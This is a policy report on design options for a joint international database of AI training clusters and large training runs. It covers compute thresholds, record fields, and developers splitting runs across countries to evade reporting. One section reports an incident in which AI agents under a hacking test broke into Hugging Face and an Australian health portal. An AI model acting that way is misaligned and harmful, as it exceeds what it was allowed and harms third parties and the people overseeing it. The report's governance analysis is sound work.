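# A joint international database of AI training clusters and training runs: design options

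## What is proposed, and the terms it uses

A joint international database of AI training would hold short records on the largest computing clusters used to train AI and the largest training runs on those clusters. The records would come from several countries, and only public agencies with enforcement powers could consult them. Researchers and policy institutes have published parts of this idea since 2023, mostly as extensions of single-country schemes, but none has set out the whole system.

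Two invented records illustrate what the database would contain. The first describes a cluster of 120,000 AI chips in a data centre near Narvik. A Norwegian firm owns the cluster, which has been in service since November 2025 and has a peak speed of 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations per second. The second describes a training run on that cluster for a customer, a company in Toronto. The training ran from 3 February to 14 May 2026 and took about 4.1 × 10²⁶ operations. The records contain only these details, and no code, training data or any part of the finished model.

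Suppose Canadian law required companies to declare every training run above 10²⁶ operations, and the Toronto company had declared none. An official at the Canadian agency who looked up the company in the database would find the run in Norway. The entry would show who trained the model, where, when and on what scale. That would be enough to justify a letter to the company and a call to the Norwegian authorities, even though the official still wouldn't know what the model can do or whether the company has an innocent explanation.

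### Compute, clusters and runs

Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI system. Its unit is the operation, a single arithmetic step by a chip. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes an operation as typically a multiplication or addition of two numbers. Much of the literature calls the unit a FLOP, short for floating-point operation, after the number format the chips use.

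Two different quantities hide behind nearly the same abbreviation. FLOP is a total and measures a training run; FLOP/s is a rate and measures a cluster. They relate as distance does to speed:

total operations = peak operations per second × share of the peak actually reached × seconds of running time

The share is always below one, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. For the invented run in Narvik, with an assumed share of 40 per cent over 100 days, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁰ × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds, or about 4.1 × 10²⁶. A cluster half the size could do the same work in 200 days. An agency that knows a cluster's size can therefore work out what its users could train in a given time, but it needs a record of the run to know what they actually trained.

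A training cluster is a set of AI chips networked closely enough to work on one training run. If 120,000 chips were scattered over a thousand offices without that networking, they would not count. A data centre is a building, and it may house several clusters. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses "cluster" for any compute that can be viewed as a single system, even when its parts are in different places, so the record for one cluster may need more than one address.

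A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or substantially changes one. It does not include running the finished model for users, which the database would not cover.

The developer is the organisation that trains the model. The compute provider is the firm that owns or operates the cluster and makes it available to paying customers or its own AI teams. These are often two companies, as in the Narvik example, but sometimes one company is both. Heim and colleagues count in-house suppliers such as Meta as providers, because otherwise a large technology company could escape the rules by calling its own use "internal".

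The last basic term is the reporting threshold, the size above which someone must report a cluster or a run. The database needs two thresholds, one for clusters, based on their rate of computation, and one for runs, based on the total computation they use. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, expected a threshold for customers to separate them fairly clearly, because most use either far less compute than a leading developer or at least as much. If they are right, few firms would be near the threshold, and few would have to report.

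### Why regulators look at compute

AI development needs data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues rated these inputs on how easy each is to detect, withhold and measure, and on how concentrated its supply is. They rated compute high on all four criteria. They gave data, algorithms and the trained model itself low ratings for detectability.

These ratings are the authors' judgements, but the reasons for them are easy to follow. An algorithm or a dataset is a file, and anyone who holds it can copy it at almost no cost and without leaving much trace. Training at the largest scale takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings with heavy power and cooling equipment. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate of only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts in 2023, and one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. The trained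 model is again a file, so a government that wants to know about a powerful model before someone releases or steals it has its best chance during training.

The chance of detecting a data centre from outside is limited because, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge, owners could put one underground or inside another industrial site. A satellite image of an ordinary data centre shows the building but not what the chips compute, and most data centres also do work unrelated to AI. A government has to get information from the owner to learn who used the chips and for how long.

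The cluster's owner usually has usage data because providers bill by the chip-hour. Egan and Heim point out that anyone can convert chip-hours into total operations without looking at the customer's code or data. The Narvik run would appear on an invoice as 288 million chip-hours. At peak speed that comes to about 1.0 × 10²⁷ operations, two and a half times the true figure, because an invoice doesn't show how far below peak speed the chips ran. Customers also rent compute for trials and refinements, which Egan and Heim estimate can bring the total to between two and four times what the final training takes. Billing data therefore gives a loose upper bound on the size of a run.

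Compute is also an imperfect proxy for danger. Egan and Heim say that some less advanced models already raise concerns about biochemical weapons without needing massive compute. A database with high compute thresholds would omit these models.

### From customer checks to an international register

The idea traces back to a gap in US export controls, which restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China but still let Chinese companies rent time on the same chips through the cloud. Egan and Heim proposed closing the gap with a banking practice called know-your-customer, which requires a bank to establish who a client really is before providing certain services.

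Under Egan and Heim's proposal, a US compute provider would check the identity, directors and ultimate owners of any customer whose total operations approach a threshold. They suggested initially setting the threshold at roughly the compute used to train GPT-4, with warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of it where the customer's needs are unclear in advance. The provider would keep the records and tell the Department of Commerce only about customers who match a "high-risk" profile. Egan and Heim also wanted allied governments to adopt matching schemes, and an intergovernmental body to share information about risks. That body would be modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. They did not propose a common store of records.

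In 2024, Heim and colleagues proposed a broader role for providers. Providers would secure AI systems against theft, keep records, verify what customers claim and, in some cases, cut off those who break the rules. Record keeping means collecting and maintaining high-level information on customers and their use of the infrastructure, and the paper distinguishes it from reporting. In many cases a provider would keep the information until an authority with a legal basis asked for it, but regulators might require the provider to report a very large training run without a specific request.

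The same paper suggests that the United States could avoid a clash with allies over privacy by letting providers report to the government of the allied country where the customer is based, if that government exchanges some information with Washington. This comes close to an international exchange and is, in outline, a system of linked national registers. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explore the international side in detail, especially its legal aspects.

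One of their co-authors, Robert Trager, explicitly called for an international reporting regime at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024). The regime would cover both developers and compute providers. It would aim to detect attempts to avoid domestic regulation, for instance by spreading the training of one system over several providers and across borders. Trager saw two obstacles. Customers of compute providers want confidentiality, which he proposed to protect by reporting only metadata where possible, meaning facts about a computation and not its content. States also have national security concerns, which may require exceptions.

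In the same month Behrens, Janků and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management*, put the most complete version on paper. They asked the G7 countries to back an International Compute Governance Consortium, open to all states, which would run a Global Compute Registry. Any entity with a large cluster located or operating in a member state would report the following:

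- the cluster's location and computing capacity;
- changes of possession, especially when part of a cluster goes to a non-member state;
- each grant of access to another entity, domestic or foreign, with the type of use and a verification of the user's identity.

The type of use could include whether the customer is training a specialised or a general model, and what risks the customer foresees. This is more than the Narvik record contains. But Behrens and colleagues do not ask for the total number of operations or the start and end dates, so their registry mainly lists clusters and their users, and an agency would have to infer the training runs from it. They cited as a precedent the 2023 US executive order on AI, which required owners of large clusters to report the clusters' location and capacity. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

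Later that year Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, compared nine areas of AI policy and placed the oversight of compute providers among those where international action brings strong benefits. The proposals agree partly because the same few people wrote them, so this paper is not independent confirmation. Heim, Trager and Behrens all co-wrote it, and Heim and Trager also co-wrote both of the long 2024 papers on compute.

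### Published or restricted

The Global Compute Registry would have a public side. Behrens and colleagues want an annual report on the amount of compute available worldwide and its projected growth, and they speak of transparency about who controls compute and who has access to it. The joint database examined here would be open only to enforcement agencies, meaning public bodies with legal power to investigate or sanction breaches of rules on AI or compute. Under a purpose limitation, those agencies could use the data only for the purposes for which the states had shared it.

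None of the proposals above contains that restriction in this form. Heim and colleagues come closest, suggesting that regulators might get high-level figures on request while detailed records stay confidential unless enforcement or legal proceedings require them. Sastry and colleagues give a reason to go further, warning that a regulator who gathers such reports in one place would become an unusually attractive target for espionage.

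The designs differ because they serve different aims. If the aim is to catch developers who train abroad to avoid the rules at home, the record needs to reach the people who can act on it, and publishing it adds little. Behrens and colleagues want public accountability for concentrations of computing power, which a closed database serves badly. Some combination of the two designs is possible, since an annual public report could give worldwide totals without naming any cluster.

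### Neighbouring registers

Several other proposals go under similar names and record different things. The joint database would combine the first two rows of this table.

| Register | What one entry describes | Who would file it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters | A set of chips networked to work together | The owner or provider | When the cluster enters service or changes hands |
| Training runs | One large training computation | The developer, the provider or both | Around the time of training |
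| Chips | A chip and its current owner | Manufacturers, sellers and resellers | At each transfer |
| Models | A finished model | The developer | Before public release |

A chip registry tracks hardware. Sastry and colleagues describe a ledger of chip transfers, possibly with a unique identifier on every chip. Auditors could search the ledger for smuggled or diverted chips. *OHGOOD*, a proposal on the internet forum LessWrong, proposes an organisation whose only task would be to keep a list of who owns AI chips. In the invented case, such a list would show that the Norwegian firm owns 120,000 chips but would omit the Toronto company, which only rented them.

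*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national registries of models. Each entry would contain far more than a summary record, including the number of parameters, the amount and origin of the training data, a description of the architecture, security standards, and the results of safety tests. Developers would file before public deployment, so a company that trained a powerful model and kept it for its own use would have nothing to file, although a register of training runs would already list the run. Both registers would record the compute used in training, and an agency with access to both could check one figure against the other.

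The phrase "AI register" also has an older, unrelated use. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) covers registers in this sense, which list the AI systems that public institutions use but do not record who trains large models.

An inspection regime is a different kind of arrangement from all of these, because inspectors check sites themselves, while a database holds what owners and developers have reported. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. A summary record gives an inspector a claim to test, but it does not alone provide that ability. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) moves towards inspection by proposing an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic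 Energy Agency, to monitor national regimes.

No joint database of AI training clusters and training runs appears to exist as of late 2026, although a few governments might share one confidentially. The closest existing rule is the European Union's AI Act, under which developers must notify the European Commission of models trained with compute above a set threshold. One body therefore receives notices for all the member states. However, the notices cover models and come from developers, so the Commission does not get a matching list of clusters from the firms that own them.

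## The argument for sharing records between countries

Even a full list of the clusters in the European Union would leave out a run that a European company carried out in Malaysia. The case for a joint database starts from gaps like this one. Pieces of it appear in most of the proposals above, and together they come to four premises:

1. When training crosses a border, each country's rules reach only part of it.
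2. Developers can move training to another country or divide it among several.
3. Records pooled from several countries would bring such moves to light.
4. Agencies gain more from pooling the records than it costs them and the companies.

There is good evidence that the computing business crosses borders, but much less that developers would move or split a training run to avoid a rule. Whether the benefits of sharing records outweigh the drawbacks depends on design choices that nobody has made yet.

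### Location and control

Governments mostly claim authority by territory, so a data centre in Norway falls under Norwegian law whoever owns it. They may also claim authority over their own citizens and companies abroad. The United States and China both have laws that oblige their companies to hand over data on request, wherever they store it. A firm that runs a data centre abroad therefore answers to two governments, and its customer may answer to a third.

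Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to estimate how often this happens. For each of 193 countries, they used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to search for "sovereign compute" projects, such as data centres, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. They checked the underlying news articles, government announcements and industry reports by hand and recorded 26 variables for each project. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024 with 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth about $360 billion.

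In this study, an operator is a company that runs the data centre or provides cloud services from it. Few projects publish their number of chips, so the study uses investment as a stand-in for computing capacity.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company (in China or abroad) | 8% | 5% | 0% |
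| Company from the host country, China excepted | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

US companies account for about 48 per cent of the investment outside the United States. Richardson and colleagues combined this with an estimate from another source that 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. Adding 48 per cent of the remaining 46 per cent to that 54 per cent suggests that the US government might have a legal claim on about 76 per cent of the world total. The same calculation gives 80 per cent for AI data centres.

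These figures are uncertain, as the paper acknowledges. More than a third of the investment has no known operator, and if US companies ran all of it, their share would be 84 per cent instead of 48. The wording of the search question probably favoured projects that a government or newspaper had described as sovereign, and some states, including China, publish little about their computing. The paper's estimate that foreign companies run about 53 per cent includes Chinese companies inside China, and without them the share is nearer 49 per cent. These problems do not change the broader finding that the location of a data centre is a poor guide to who runs it. A foreign government or company had some role in 537 of the 775 projects.

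The study weakens the case for a database in one respect. An American agency could learn about much of the training abroad by questioning American companies, so it needs other countries' records least. Most governments can't do this. The study found both US and Chinese operators in five countries, including Norway. A Norwegian agency can inspect the buildings but has little power over the parent companies. Even for the US government, a legal claim does not amount to control. Richardson and colleagues expect it would have to negotiate such claims with the host countries.

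### Moving a run, or splitting it

Training is easy to move because customers rent clusters remotely. Heim and colleagues warn that strict rules in one country would push customers, and some providers, towards countries with laxer rules. Governments that doubt the risks of AI might try to attract them, as Ireland attracted multinationals with low corporate tax. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a 2023 submission to the US Department of Commerce, Heim and Egan add that American cloud companies could transfer their overseas data centres to foreign entities outside the reach of US rules.

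Heim and Egan expect data-protection laws, and the faster service that customers get from a nearby data centre, to slow this flight at first. Speed of service hardly matters for training, though. They say themselves that a cluster in the middle of a training run usually exchanges little traffic with the outside world, so it could be almost anywhere. It is unclear how many developers would move, and Heim and colleagues ask for research on the question. For now, the prediction rests mostly on analogy with tax and banking.

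A developer can also avoid reporting without relocating, by dividing a training run between countries. Banks call the equivalent practice structuring, in which a client breaks a large payment into small ones to stay below the amount that triggers a report. Suppose countries A, B and C each set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and A requires its developers to declare any larger run, wherever they train. A developer based in A rents a cluster in B and trains a model for 6 × 10²⁵ operations. It then copies the half-trained model to a second provider, in C, and continues for another 6 × 10²⁵. Each part is below the threshold, but the whole run uses 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and the developer does not declare it to A as required.

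Neither provider sees anything it has to report. The agency in A sees even less, because none of the computing took place on its territory. Yet each half of the split run would take about 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and cost about $210 million in rent. These figures are scaled from Heim and Egan's 2023 calculation that a run of 10²⁶ operations in 60 days would need at least 48,000 H100s and cost at least $350 million in rent.

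Sharing only records above the threshold would not expose this developer, because B and C would have none to share. The database therefore needs a reporting line well below the legal threshold. Heim and Egan similarly recommend that providers share information on customers approaching the threshold, and they suggest a cryptographic method that would reveal only the customers who also use a lot of compute elsewhere. The table gives the smallest number of providers a developer would need to keep each part of an equally divided run below the line.

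| Reporting line | Total run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Total run of 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 2 providers | 11 providers |
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 3 providers | 21 providers |
| 10²⁵ | 13 providers | 101 providers |

Heim and colleagues use the upper right-hand case to argue that structuring is less of a threat than it looks. A new generation of models usually takes about ten times the compute of the previous one. If the threshold sits just above today's models, a developer of the next generation would have to find more than ten providers with enough capacity and use them all without anyone noticing. The argument holds for an increase of that size, but it is weak for a run that exceeds the threshold by a fifth, which can be split between two providers. Lowering the threshold would fix most of this weakness, but it would also mean recording more customers who have done nothing wrong.

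If the database recorded runs above 5 × 10²⁵ operations, an official in A would find two entries for the same company, on consecutive dates, that add up to more than the threshold. The official would have grounds to ask about them, but the entries wouldn't prove a breach. The company might have legally trained two separate models of 6 × 10²⁵ operations each, and rented from two providers because neither had enough free chips. If the developer had rented the clusters through two shell companies, the official might not connect the entries unless the providers had recorded who ultimately owned those companies.

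Some split runs would be detected without any international exchange of records. Heim and colleagues consider detection relatively straightforward when both data centres belong to the same provider, since one company holds all the usage data. If a government required a global provider to report on its customers worldwide, the reports could give at least that government some of the information the database would provide.

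### Four tests of what to share

To judge which parts of AI policy deserve international effort, Dennis and colleagues asked how strongly four factors give states a reason to act together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the same four problems:

- cross-border effects, where an AI system built in one country does harm in another;
- regulatory arbitrage, where firms relocate to avoid stricter rules;
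- uneven capacity, where some governments are much better equipped to regulate than others;
- interoperability, where incompatible national standards divide markets or make safety measures less effective.

Besides oversight of compute providers, Dennis and colleagues found strong benefits for content provenance (tracing where a text or image came from), model evaluations, incident monitoring and risk-management protocols. They found lower or mixed benefits for chip distribution, data privacy, data provenance and bias mitigation, which they would leave to national governments or to lighter forms of cooperation.

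All four factors are present in the split run. The finished model could do harm in a country that had no part in its training. The developer benefits from the differences between three sets of rules. The agency in A depends on B and C having officials who can collect and interpret usage data, which many governments would struggle to do. Incompatible standards could make the shared figures unreliable even among willing partners. Suppose the chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed, and B counts the operations they could have performed at peak speed while C counts those they actually performed. For identical work, the provider in B would report 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations and the one in C 6 × 10²⁵, and the sum of the two figures would be meaningless.

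Agencies also need an agreed way to act on a match. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) observes that cross-border law enforcement on AI lacks standard procedures. It proposes common rules for sharing information, investigating jointly and collecting evidence, citing the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime as a precedent.

Chips fit the four tests less well, and Heim and Egan's comparison of chip sales with cloud access suggests why. An exporting government can decide where a chip goes first, but it has no direct control over resale and cannot monitor what the chip computes. A cloud provider knows how much compute each customer is currently using and can cut a customer off at short notice. An agency can therefore act on a shared record of cloud use, whereas a record of chip sales soon goes out of date.

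Wide cooperation is also less necessary for chips, since the United States and its allies dominate the manufacture of the most advanced ones and can restrict exports by themselves. They have political reasons to keep control of exports to themselves. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reports that a US congressional committee advanced a range of export-control bills in April 2026, while another bill, aimed at the diversion of chips to adversaries, especially China, was already before Congress. A government that uses chips as leverage over a rival won't want the rival's help in running the controls. But chips are smuggled across borders, which may be one reason the verdict on chips was mixed rather than negative. Access to chips could still be a reward for countries that join the database.

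These tests cover the reasons to cooperate but not the drawbacks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, states give up some sovereignty and have less room to experiment with different rules, and negotiations between countries with different values can drag on. The costs to companies look modest by comparison. Heim and Egan cite an estimate that customer checks and related measures against financial crime cost institutions in the United States and Canada 56.7 billion dollars in 2022. But banks have to check every customer, whereas fewer than a dozen organisations trained models with anything close to 10²⁶ operations in 2023. That number will have grown since, and a lower reporting threshold would raise it further. The most serious drawback might be the risk of a leak, and the harm would depend on what the records contain and where governments keep them.

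### Two countries with most of the compute

A joint database may seem out of proportion to the problem. According to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* also puts the combined American and Chinese share above 90 per cent. If a few firms in two countries do most frontier training, perhaps the two governments could talk to each other, and other countries could ask either of them for information.

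This is a fair point for the best-known developers, whose regulators know who they are and can write to them without consulting a database. But direct contact between the governments of the United States and China is hard to arrange, and although these countries have the most information to share with each other, they are also the least likely to share it. Heim and colleagues note that the two are competing for leadership in AI, and that states would have strong incentives to misuse any access they gained through an oversight scheme.

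The remaining tenth matters too, because a developer that wants to avoid scrutiny would look there first. Richardson and colleagues found more than 10 billion dollars of existing or planned projects in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa with no identifiable American or Chinese operator. It is unclear how many of these projects could host a large training run, and some of the unidentified operators may be American, but a developer needs only one or two suitable clusters.

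Bilateral contact also becomes clumsy as the number of countries rises. Heim and Egan would begin with the United Kingdom, the European Union, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Japan and South Korea. Together with the United States, that makes eight parties and 28 pairs. More importantly, an agency has to know whom to ask and what to ask about. In the split-run case, the agency in A could discover the split with two phone calls, to B and to C, but it would only make them if it already suspected the company. A system that routinely matched records could raise that suspicion.

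Compute is concentrated in a few countries, which is a good argument for starting small. A database with half a dozen members, including the United States, could cover most of the capacity outside China.

### What public data already show

Several research groups use satellite images, planning documents and company announcements to find large data centres. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, publishes a dataset of AI supercomputers. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, who compiled it, estimated that as of March 2025 it covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the total performance of such machines worldwide. Coverage may well be better for the largest sites, which attract the most press attention.

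The study of 775 data centres had similar limits. It could not identify an operator for more than half of the projects, although the operator's name is one of the most basic facts a summary record would contain. Heim and Egan cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres with more than 10 megawatts of power, which they considered enough for a large training run in 2023. Only a minority of these hosted AI chips, and nobody knew the exact number.

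Better images and more diligent searching would improve these counts, but they wouldn't reveal the customers. In the split-run case, a patient observer might identify both data centres, estimate their power supply and guess the number of chips, but couldn't learn that the same company had rented both, one after the other. The providers know who rented them. Heim and Egan point out that in 2023 anyone who wanted more than 512 AI chips at once usually had to negotiate with the provider, so a run of this size leaves a contract and invoices.

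Public data can reveal clusters that no one has reported, such as when a satellite image shows a new cluster that has no entry in the database. They also reduce the value of keeping some details secret, such as the address of a building that anyone can look up. A database of clusters alone would add only moderately to what public researchers already collect. Linking each cluster to the companies that train on it would add more.

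### Harms that leave no trace in the records

Events in 2026 raise a more awkward objection. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack. OpenAI's agents also entered a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system.

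Suppose Australia had belonged to a joint database, and the model behind those agents had come from a training run above the threshold. An Australian official could have looked up OpenAI and found the cluster, the dates of training and the number of operations. The entry would not have indicated that agents were active, that they could reach Australian systems or that a health portal might be at risk, because a summary record does not cover a model's abilities or its use after training.

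The records might have helped a little after the intrusion. If investigators had traced the traffic to a particular data centre, they could have used the list of clusters to find out which company owned it and which foreign agency to call. The list of training runs would have added almost nothing. Heim and colleagues claim that providers' records would help investigators identify who was responsible for an incident, but they mean a wider set of records, which link customers to their use of the infrastructure for any purpose.

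One reply is to widen the database. Heim and colleagues suggest thresholds for deploying AI systems as well as for training them. The deployment thresholds could depend on the scale of use, the system's access to the internet and its ability to act with little supervision. A rule on internet access and unsupervised action would come much closer to covering what went wrong in these cases, but it would need far more detail than an invoice contains. Heim and colleagues accept that providers cannot verify many finer properties without access to the customer's code and data. Collecting that detail would make a closed database of short entries much more intrusive.

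It seems more sensible to accept that the database would serve a narrower purpose. Heim and colleagues say that oversight through compute providers suits the risks of large-scale training and deployment, and that governments will need other measures for the rest. A record of a large foreign run could lead an agency to ask about safety tests months before the model is in use. But an agency dealing with intruders in a health portal needs a quick warning from the developer, which should come through incident monitoring, another of the areas where Dennis and colleagues found strong benefits from international action.

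## What the records would contain

To follow up a foreign training run, an agency needs a record detailed enough to identify the company and compare the run with a legal threshold. Any further detail would add to the harm if the record leaked. The tables below combine fields from several proposals and rules, and fill the gaps with illustrative examples. Nobody has rated the sensitivity of the individual fields, so the sensitivity column is a rough judgement.

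**Cluster record**

| Field | Use | Sensitivity | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site or sites | Shows which country's officials can visit | Low for most commercial sites, high for undisclosed ones | Past US rule, published proposal |
| Owner, operator and parent company | Gives an agency someone to write to | Low | Illustration, based on bank checks |
| Peak operations per second | Limits what anyone could train there in a given time | Moderate | Past US rule, published proposal |
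| Type and number of chips | Lets an agency check the peak speed | High where export controls apply | Published proposal |
| Network speed | Shows whether the chips can work on one run | Moderate | Past US rule |
| Date of entry into service | Shows when training could have begun | Low, except for planned clusters | Illustration |
| Changes of possession | Keeps the owner's name up to date | Low | Published proposal |

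**Training-run record**

| Field | Use | Sensitivity | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and its ultimate owners | Connects runs under different company names | High, because it reveals a customer | Published proposal |
| Cluster used | Links the run to a place and a provider | High | Illustration |
| Start and end dates | Shows whether two runs follow each other | High until the model is public | Published proposal |
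| Total operations, as a range | Allows comparison with a threshold | High during training, moderate later | Published proposal; the range is an illustration |
| Method of estimate | Makes figures from two countries comparable | Low | Published proposal |
| Earlier run it builds on | Allows an agency to add up stages of training | Moderate | Illustration |
| Status: planned, running, finished or abandoned | Shows whether there is still time to act | High while planned | Illustration |

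The run record leaves out the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) and the amount of training data, although one way of calculating total training compute uses both. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, notes that developers may regard these details as proprietary. The database can store the total while the developer keeps the inputs.

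Safety information is missing too. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule under which officials would have followed up an initial report with questions. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, *US Signals Expanded AI Export Regulations in Forthcoming Reporting Requirements* (2024), those questions would have covered how the finished model is protected against theft and the results of tests in which specialists try to make it misbehave. The same sequence would suit a joint database, with a short entry for every company and a detailed inquiry for the few whose entries call for one.

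### Which clusters to list

A rule can define a large cluster by its speed, network, chips or electricity supply, and four texts make different choices. The last column converts each threshold into a number of Nvidia H100 chips, assuming each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and draws 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power.

| Text | Threshold | Status | In H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
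| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁰ operations per second, network above 100 gigabits per second, one data centre | Revoked in January 2025 | About 100,000 |
| Commerce Department's proposed rule (2024) | 10²⁰ operations per second, network above 300 gigabits per second | Proposed under the revoked order | About 100,000 |
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive (2023) | 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment | In force | About 400 |
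| Draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025) | Computing capacity of 16 H100s | Proposal | 16 |

Peak speed is the most direct measure because it indicates how much training a cluster can do in a day. The network condition excludes groups of chips that could not work together on one run. The Commerce Department would have narrowed the definition to more specialised machines by raising the required network speed to 300 gigabits per second. The department estimated that between zero and fifteen companies exceeded its thresholds at the time, according to Freshfields.

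"Peak speed" needs a further definition. Chips can store numbers in 16 bits or, less precisely, in 8, and as Erben and colleagues explain, halving the number of bits typically doubles the speed. Some chips double it again when half the values in a calculation are zero, a technique called sparsity. A cluster listed at 10²⁰ operations per second could therefore contain 100,000, 50,000 or 25,000 H100s, depending on which figure from the manufacturer's data sheet the owner uses. The record of a single run can use the format in which the developer trained, but a cluster has many users, so its form has to specify a format, for instance 16 bits without sparsity.

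Electricity is easier to check from outside, because someone has to build a grid connection for a large data centre. The EU directive uses it for a different purpose. It makes operators report energy and water use, whether they run a bank's servers or an AI cluster, so the resulting database doesn't show which sites contain AI chips or who rents them. A threshold in kilowatts also becomes stricter over time, because each new generation of chips does more operations with the same power.

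The institute's draft treaty, which aims to prevent the development of superintelligent AI, sets its limit in H100 equivalents, so it effectively limits computing speed. A cluster at the limit of sixteen H100s, running at 40 per cent of its peak speed, would need about 500 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A limit that low makes sense in a treaty that tries to stop large-scale training and leave no room for exceptions. In a database for finding a few very large runs, it would add so many entries from university departments that the useful ones would be hard to find.

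### From cluster to run

The cluster threshold should depend on which training runs the database is meant to catch. A cluster rated at 10²⁰ operations per second, running at 34 per cent of its peak speed, would complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 34 days. Erben and colleagues put the usual share of peak speed for language models at between 20 and 60 per cent, so the same run would take between about 19 and 58 days.

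| Share of peak speed reached | Days to 10²⁵ operations | Days to 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.8 | 58 |
| 34% | 3.4 | 34 |
| 60% | 1.9 | 19 |

Developers usually train for longer than this. Erben and colleagues give two to four months as typical for the most advanced systems, so a much smaller cluster can do a run of 10²⁶ operations. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, which have a combined peak speed of about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, a sixth of the executive order's threshold for clusters. The run took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the EU's threshold for runs. A European official checking a list of clusters based on the American definition would not have found one of that size.

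Deriving the cluster threshold from the run threshold could close this gap. Suppose the database should list every cluster able to do 10²⁶ operations within 180 days, even if only at the favourable rate of 60 per cent. Dividing 10²⁶ by 0.6 and by the number of seconds in 180 days gives about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, or roughly 11,000 H100s. For runs of 10²⁵, the figure is about 1,100 H100s. No published proposal derives its cluster threshold in this way. Doing so would lengthen the list of clusters considerably, but an agency that finds a reportable run in the database could then expect to find its cluster there too.

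### Which runs to list

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most advanced models and can significantly affect the EU market. The developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a lower figure, 10²³ operations, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

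American state laws set a compute threshold ten times higher than the EU AI Act's. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same figure. The federal executive order also used 10²⁶, and nothing has replaced it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of rules on the use of AI models after training, describes the British equivalent as an emerging code of practice without statutory force.

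None of these laws produces a list of training runs. The Californian law requires developers to publish safety documents and report serious incidents, so a state official may learn about a model without learning where or when the company trained it. The European notices come closer because they must include evidence about the amount of compute, but Erben and colleagues find it unclear whether the AI Act also lets the Commission obtain data from compute providers. The revoked executive order went further on this point by requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained highly capable models.

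A joint database therefore has to accommodate two legal thresholds, a factor of ten apart. If it recorded only runs above 10²⁶, it would omit most of the models the Commission regulates. If it recorded runs above 10²⁵, the American agencies would receive many records of runs their rules do not cover. The number is hard to predict, since projections by Erben and colleagues for the number of models above 10²⁵ at dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. Erben and colleagues recommend that the EU raise its threshold to 10²⁶ to concentrate on the ten or twenty most advanced models.

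Members don't strictly need to agree on the legal threshold. The database could record every run above the lowest threshold any member needs, and each agency could search above its own. But to catch split runs, the recording threshold would have to fall to perhaps 5 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, half the European threshold and a modest run by 2026 standards. The Commission would have to either accept a very long list or have a poor chance of noticing split runs.

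### Counting the operations

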